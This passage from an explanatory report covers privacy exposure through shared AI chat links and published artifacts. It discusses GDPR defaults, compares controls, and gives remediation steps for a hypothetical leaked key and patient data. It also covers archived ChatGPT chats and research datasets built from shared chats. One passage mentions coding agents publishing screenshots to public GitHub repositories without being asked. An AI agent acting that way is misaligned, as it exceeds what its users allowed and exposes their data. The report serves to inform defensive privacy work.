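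Even with good rates, the comparison would be unfair because people chose these services for different purposes, Docs.com to publish documents and Trello to organise work. The services also had different users and warnings, and reporters can find exposures more easily on a site with a good search bar. A service could get a better answer by randomly assigning new users different sharing defaults, then counting how many later revoked a link or reported that they hadn't meant to publish something.

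### What European law requires

Article 25(2) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to process only the data necessary for each purpose by default. This applies to how much data the controller collects, what it does with that data, how long it keeps it and who can access it. A company therefore has to limit both access and retention by default to comply.

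The article also specifically bars controllers from making personal data accessible by default to "an indefinite number of natural persons" without "the individual's intervention". A site that automatically published every upload would have trouble meeting this rule if the files contained personal data. It is harder to say whether clicking "Share" counts as the individual's intervention when the shared page later appears in a search engine.

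There is a reasonable case that a share link complies with Article 25 of the GDPR even if search engines can index the page. The chat stays private until the user chooses an option that openly mentions "anyone with the link". The European Data Protection Board's final guidelines on Article 25, adopted in October 2020, accept privacy settings as a way for people to control public access to their data. Search engines make the page easier to find but don't change who can open it, and the article restricts access rather than discovery.

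That last argument is weaker than it looks. In its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that search engines make data accessible to people who would not otherwise have found the page. In its guidelines, the Board similarly warns that publication can spread data further than the person intended, mentions search engines in particular, and advises controllers to let people intervene before their data reach the open internet. Someone who clicks a button to send a chat to one colleague has intervened, but arguably only in the sharing that the button described.

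In September 2023, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly because it had made children's accounts public by default. The European Data Protection Board had found that TikTok's pop-ups steered children towards publishing, for instance by showing "Post Now" in bold beside a paler "Cancel". The finding relied on the GDPR's general fairness requirement, and regulators are stricter when children are involved, but it suggests that a company can't rely on a user's click if its design pushed the user towards it.

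Clicking a button that mentions search engines is probably a sufficient intervention for search listing, but it is doubtful that clicking one that mentions only "anyone with the link" is enough. Anthropic used the clearer wording for published Claude artifacts and the vaguer wording for shared chats. None of these authorities was considering an AI share link, so a regulator could decide differently. Under the *Google Spain* judgment, the search engine is also responsible for its own listings, even when a website could have prevented them with robots.txt or noindex.

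Whoever clicks the button can make that choice only for their own data. The Board's guidelines refer to an intervention by the person the data describe, and if the Trial 214 manager shares the dashboard, Anna Berg has not intervened. The drug company would normally be the controller here, so it would be responsible for the disclosure even if the AI provider had chosen the default. Under the guidelines, controllers that use ready-made software should check it and switch off functions that don't fit their purpose, which for the drug company could include public links.

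## Preventing exposure and removing copies

Most of the exposures described so far have a sensible control, but no single control stops them all. For example, requiring a login keeps crawlers away from a shared chat but does not protect a trace on a monitoring service. In the table, "reasoning only" marks controls that should work because of how they are built, but that no published study has tested against this kind of exposure.

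| Control | What it stops | What it leaves | Evidence | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named recipients who sign in | Strangers, crawlers and forwarded links | Copies that a recipient makes | Reasoning only | Every reader needs an account |
| Links that expire | Later use of an old link | Anything that happens before the date | Reasoning only | Links in old documents stop working |
| Preview of everything to be shared | Sharing earlier messages or files by mistake | Data the preview doesn't display | Reasoning only | Time, especially with long chats |
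| Scan for secrets before publication | Keys and passwords in known formats | Names, illnesses and unusual passwords | Weak results on chats and agent messages | False alarms |
| Noindex on pages crawlers can fetch | Listing by search engines that obey it | Anyone with the link, and archives | One case, combined with removal requests | Pages meant for the public are harder to find |
| Less text in logs and traces | Exposure to other staff, suppliers and intruders | The transcript and other copies | A test of a related method | Developers find faults more slowly |
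| Caches separated by user | Wrong deliveries and timing attacks | Leaks within one account | Tests of three providers | Slightly slower or dearer replies |
| Approval before an agent publishes | Pages that nobody asked for | Approval without reading | Reasoning only | Interruptions |

### How far each control goes

Restricting a shared page to named recipients protects it best, but makes sharing less convenient. On Claude, for example, an outside statistician would need an account to read one chat. According to Anthropic, a pending artifact invitation expires after 30 days, but an accepted one doesn't. OpenAI doesn't let users restrict share links to named recipients.

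Requiring a login protects data less than restricting access to named readers. Newer Claude artifacts shared with "Anyone with the link" open only for people signed in to Claude. This should keep crawlers out, but a stranger who finds the link can create an account and open the artifact.

An expiry date limits how long a leaked link works. Gemini deletes public links after six months by default, according to Google, while ChatGPT's links have no expiry date. Six months leaves plenty of time for exposure, since Cyjax's test upload appeared in search results after 30 minutes. A 30-day limit would still have closed the many flagged addresses that Ramadan and colleagues found open after 75 days.

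OpenAI tells users to review the entire preview before they send a link. This review would reveal a forgotten message about Anna Berg, but the Trial 214 dashboard could look harmless even if its code contained every row of patient data.

Scanning for secrets works best on text with a fixed format. julian-b.xyz's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025) describes running TruffleHog, a program that looks for credentials, on a large collection of shared chats. The program "didn't seem to work too well". Simple text patterns and a manual review then turned up identifiers of Amazon cloud keys and an API token. The post doesn't count hits or misses, so it doesn't show how often the scanner fails. Filters of this kind also missed most of the leaks in the AgentLeak benchmark. Scanning before publication is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and one live key can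 do a lot of damage.

The search marketing agency Growtika reports in *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025) that OpenAI added noindex to shared ChatGPT pages in the summer of 2025 and asked Google to remove them. Tens of thousands of results disappeared, but because OpenAI took both steps, it is unclear how much noindex would have achieved alone. OpenAI's robots.txt still let crawlers fetch the pages, which was probably the right setting because a block would have kept Google from reading the noindex instruction. Growtika, however, treats the setting as an oversight.

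The closest test of log redaction is in AgentLeak, which redacted internal messages and memory. This removed most leaks and slightly reduced the number of tasks completed. Logs should be easier to redact, since an agent doesn't usually need its own log to finish a task. The evidence for separate caches is better, because Fahey tested three providers directly.

Nobody seems to have measured whether human approval stops agents from publishing things they shouldn't. Approval should work better if the agent says who will be able to see the material. The developers whose agents posted screenshots on GitHub would probably have approved "Upload screenshots?" but might have stopped at "Create a public repository?" If an agent asks about every step, people may start approving everything, so it makes sense to ask only before a step that gives more people access.

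Companies can also turn off public links, but this may not close links that already exist. Google's *Turn conversation sharing on or off* explains that public links to Gemini chats are off by default for organisations. If an administrator turns them on and later off, the old links stay open until someone deletes them in the Gemini app.

### Removing one exposed chat

Suppose the Trial 214 manager used a personal Claude account and pasted in an access key, a code that lets programs open the drug company's cloud storage. The manager then shared the chat by public link and published the dashboard Claude had made. A colleague posted both addresses on a forum, and they now appear in Google and Bing. The manager and the company could respond in this order:

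| Step | Who can do it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revoke the access key | An administrator of the storage account | Usually minutes |
| 2. Turn off the chat's share link | The manager | Immediate |
| 3. Unpublish the dashboard | The manager | No delay mentioned by Anthropic |
| 4. Ask Google to delist both addresses | Anyone with a Google account | Up to a few days |
| 5. Ask Bing to delist them | The manager, through a separate tool | Up to four weeks |
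| 6. Ask web archives to exclude them | The manager, as holder of the account | No deadline and no guarantee |
| 7. Delete the original chat | The manager | Normally up to 30 days to clear from Anthropic's systems |

Revoking the key comes first because it also protects against unknown copies. Visits to the decoy pages in the LeakyLinks study suggest that strangers may find a key quickly. Programs that relied on the old key will need a new one. If the chat also contains patient data, the manager should turn off the link at the same time, because nobody can revoke a diagnosis.

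Before turning off the link, the manager should save the exact address of each page and a private copy of what the pages showed. The company will need the copy to work out whose data it exposed, and the search engines will need the addresses. Anthropic says Claude's privacy settings list each shared chat with its title, date and link.

Setting the chat to "Private" disables the link immediately, but other settings that sound protective may not. On ChatGPT, an existing share link stays open after the user locks the chat or opts out of model training.

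If the dashboard is one of Claude's older artifacts, the manager clicks "Unpublish". The manager can't publish the same artifact again, and Anthropic permanently deletes any data stored in it. If colleagues had typed notes into the dashboard, the manager should copy them before unpublishing it. The manager has to set a newer artifact to "Only you" instead, and can't do this in Claude's phone apps.

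### Getting out of search results

The manager has to disable the pages before asking Google to delist them. Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool* is for people who don't own the website, and it works only if the page is gone or has changed significantly. According to Google's *Denials for refresh outdated content or SafeSearch label requests*, a request fails if Google can still open the page. Each address needs a separate request, and it must match the address in the search result exactly, including capital letters.

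If the address now shows different content, Google asks for one or two words that appeared in the search result but are no longer on the page. It then removes the text under the result, though the address can stay listed until the next crawl. This process might apply to deleted Gemini links, which redirect visitors to Gemini's home page.

Delisting by Google doesn't affect other search engines. For Bing, Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* directs people to a separate Content Removal Tool. In *Remove outdated URL/image from Bing Cache*, a support adviser told Kuhlmann (2025) that a request could take up to four weeks, and that Bing might otherwise return to the page after a week or a month. In *Bing Webmaster Content Removal Tool not working*, synchropsy (2025) complained in December that Bing still showed personal information from deleted pages and that the tool rejected the request.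 We can't tell from one complaint how common this is, but it is a good reason to check the results again later.

Anthropic can do more than the manager because it owns the website. Google's tool for site owners hides an address from search results for about six months and clears Google's stored copy, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Search Console launches new removals tool*. If many users' chats are exposed, Anthropic can also request removal of all the chats, including those of users who don't know they are affected.

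### Why deleting the chat comes last

Deleting a chat can leave its public copy online. Carat's *Delete shared chat links*, a help page for an AI agent product, warns that a shared link stays accessible after the user deletes the original chat. The forum software Discourse had the same problem. In *Shared AI conversations*, one of its developers wrote that deleting a message did not remove its public share, and was "torn" about whether it should.

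The main chatbots also differ in what happens to a share link when a user deletes the chat. On ChatGPT, deleting a chat removes its share link, but any task link stays open. On Gemini, deleting any part of a shared chat removes the public link, and deleting the whole chat also deletes documents and apps made in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. Anthropic's instructions for unsharing don't cover deleted chats, so Claude users should turn off the link themselves.

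Removing a chat from an account requires deleting it rather than archiving it. OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* explains that an archived chat stays in the account, along with any data it used from connected apps such as Google Drive. Disconnecting the app doesn't remove that data either. After deletion, some details may remain in the agent's memory, and a court order may require the provider to keep the chat.

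None of these steps removes copies that readers have saved. Someone who opened a shared ChatGPT or Gemini chat and continued it may have a copy in their own account, which the original owner can't delete.

### Asking a web archive to remove a page

Removing copies from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is the least predictable step. *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?* asks for the web addresses, the period to exclude, and the dates when the requester controlled the site or account. Staff review each request and promise no particular outcome.

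The manager has a reasonable case because the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* accepts requests from the holder of the account that posted a page. Anna Berg would have a harder time, because the form says that a mention of someone's name is typically not enough. As a patient, she might have to rely on the manager or Anthropic to ask. The Archive has a separate procedure for intimate images posted without consent.

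### The ChatGPT chats in the Internet Archive

The best-known case began in August 2025, just after OpenAI removed the option to make ChatGPT chats discoverable. Henk van Ess, working with the researcher Nicolas Deleur, found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine and reported the finding in *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), published in his investigative newsletter Digital Digging. Nearly 50,000 shared chats had just disappeared from Google, but the archived copies still opened.

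Van Ess asked Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, whether OpenAI had tried to remove these addresses. Graham said the Archive had received no large-scale request to remove them, but would "probably honor" one from OpenAI. OpenAI didn't respond to Digital Digging.

According to Digital Digging, Google could no longer find the ChatGPT conversations, but people could still open them through the Archive. The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) reported on 11 August that more than 100,000 chats were still accessible through internet searches, which is a little misleading given Digital Digging's account.

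The Archive later closed access to the chats. In *Edition 5*, a reporter who writes as Hakan describes listing 101,464 archived pages and downloading more than 10,000. When he tried to get the rest a few days later, the Archive refused every request, and the command that had produced the list no longer returned anything useful. Hakan concluded that the Archive had removed the chats, though the refusals show only that outsiders can't read them. It is unclear from these accounts who asked for the change, or whether OpenAI did.

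Many copies remain elsewhere. Hakan (2025) still had about 15,000 of the pages on 12 December 2025, according to *Edition 6*. The Washington Post had downloaded 93,268 conversations using van Ess's list, according to its method statement, quoted in aritang's *ChatGPT usage*. It analysed about 47,000 of them and found that people mostly wanted advice and companionship (summarised in Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data*).

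These counts can't be added together because the collections overlap. Some counts may also include the same chat more than once, since the Archive can save a page several times. Even so, they all indicate that the Archive held roughly 100,000 ChatGPT chats.

An archive can also help people find pages that are still online. The researcher at julian-b.xyz took lists of addresses from the Archive, requested many of the chats from the AI services, and found 143,142 retrievable chats from services including ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Copilot. Turning off a share link would have protected a chat from this kind of collection, even if its address stayed in the Archive's list, but it would not have removed any copy the Archive had already saved.

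The Claude pages in that collection showed their creators' full names. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's shared links as anonymous by default, but a chat's contents can still identify its owner.

### Copies in research datasets

Researchers have turned shared chats into datasets that others reuse. *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (2025) used ShareGPT, a public collection of about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations, to develop a privacy tool. Amazon's detection software flagged 3,461 samples as containing personal data. These were a minority, but anyone who downloaded the collection had access to them.

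Yan and colleagues tried to remove such data from ShareChat. Their software searched for names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses in several languages, and they replaced user identifiers. They do not list access keys among the types searched for, so a key might have remained.

The paper justifies the collection by arguing that people who create a share link "establish a clear intent for public visibility". That claim is too strong. OpenAI removed its search option because people were sharing things by accident, and someone who sends a link to one colleague hasn't necessarily agreed to appear in a dataset. The paper's safeguards, including a ban on trying to identify users, are more persuasive.

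Datasets also spread through later research. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reuses ShareChat along with two other collections. It limits new copies by sending readers to the original datasets instead of republishing the conversations. But turning off a share link in 2026 could not remove a chat that researchers had downloaded the year before.

Other researchers have asked for consent first. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) analysed ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people who agreed to donate them and were paid. *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of coding-agent sessions, includes only developers who had opted in to recording and published their session logs. *SWE-chat* used one program to remove personal information and TruffleHog to remove credentials before release, but doesn't report how much either program missed.

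Private collectors may take fewer precautions. Enterprise DNA's *A GitHub archival project is racing to preserve exposed Claude Share links* describes a project that had copied 1,528 Claude chats before Anthropic could close them. The account is brief and secondhand, so the figure needs confirmation. Anthropic acknowledged in the statement quoted by Schneier that outside services may archive shared chats.

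### What an organisation can check afterwards

The drug company should first check whether anyone used the access key. If the storage service was recording requests, its log may show when someone used the key, from which internet address, and which files they opened. A log with no suspicious requests would suggest that no outsider used the key, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had read the chat.

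The manager can then open every saved address in a private browser window, without signing in, to confirm that the pages are no longer accessible. Someone should also search Google, Bing and the Wayback Machine for the addresses and for a distinctive but harmless phrase from the chat. It is better not to search for patients' names or a live key, since that would send them to another company.

Account records help find other shared chats, but they are incomplete. A personal ChatGPT export includes each shared chat's title and link identifier but leaves out links to scheduled tasks. OpenAI's Compliance API, which Enterprise customers use to review activity, also omits these links. ChatGPT Business has no data export. The drug company's administrators can't inspect the manager's personal account, so they depend on the manager to check it.

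Who opened the page matters most for the patients, and usually only the provider can investigate that. Its server logs may show the time and internet address of each visit, and whether the visitor appeared to be a crawler. Some services show users a little of this information. For example, Perplexity's shared pages included view counts when Yan and colleagues collected them. Even a full log can't show what a visitor did with the text afterwards.

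The provider can also check what search engines received. Google gives site owners a report on the pages where its crawler found noindex, and a tool that shows the code the crawler fetched. These records could help establish what Southern couldn't about the Claude exposure. Providers don't keep every log for long, so as soon as the company discovers the exposure, it should ask Anthropic to preserve the relevant records.
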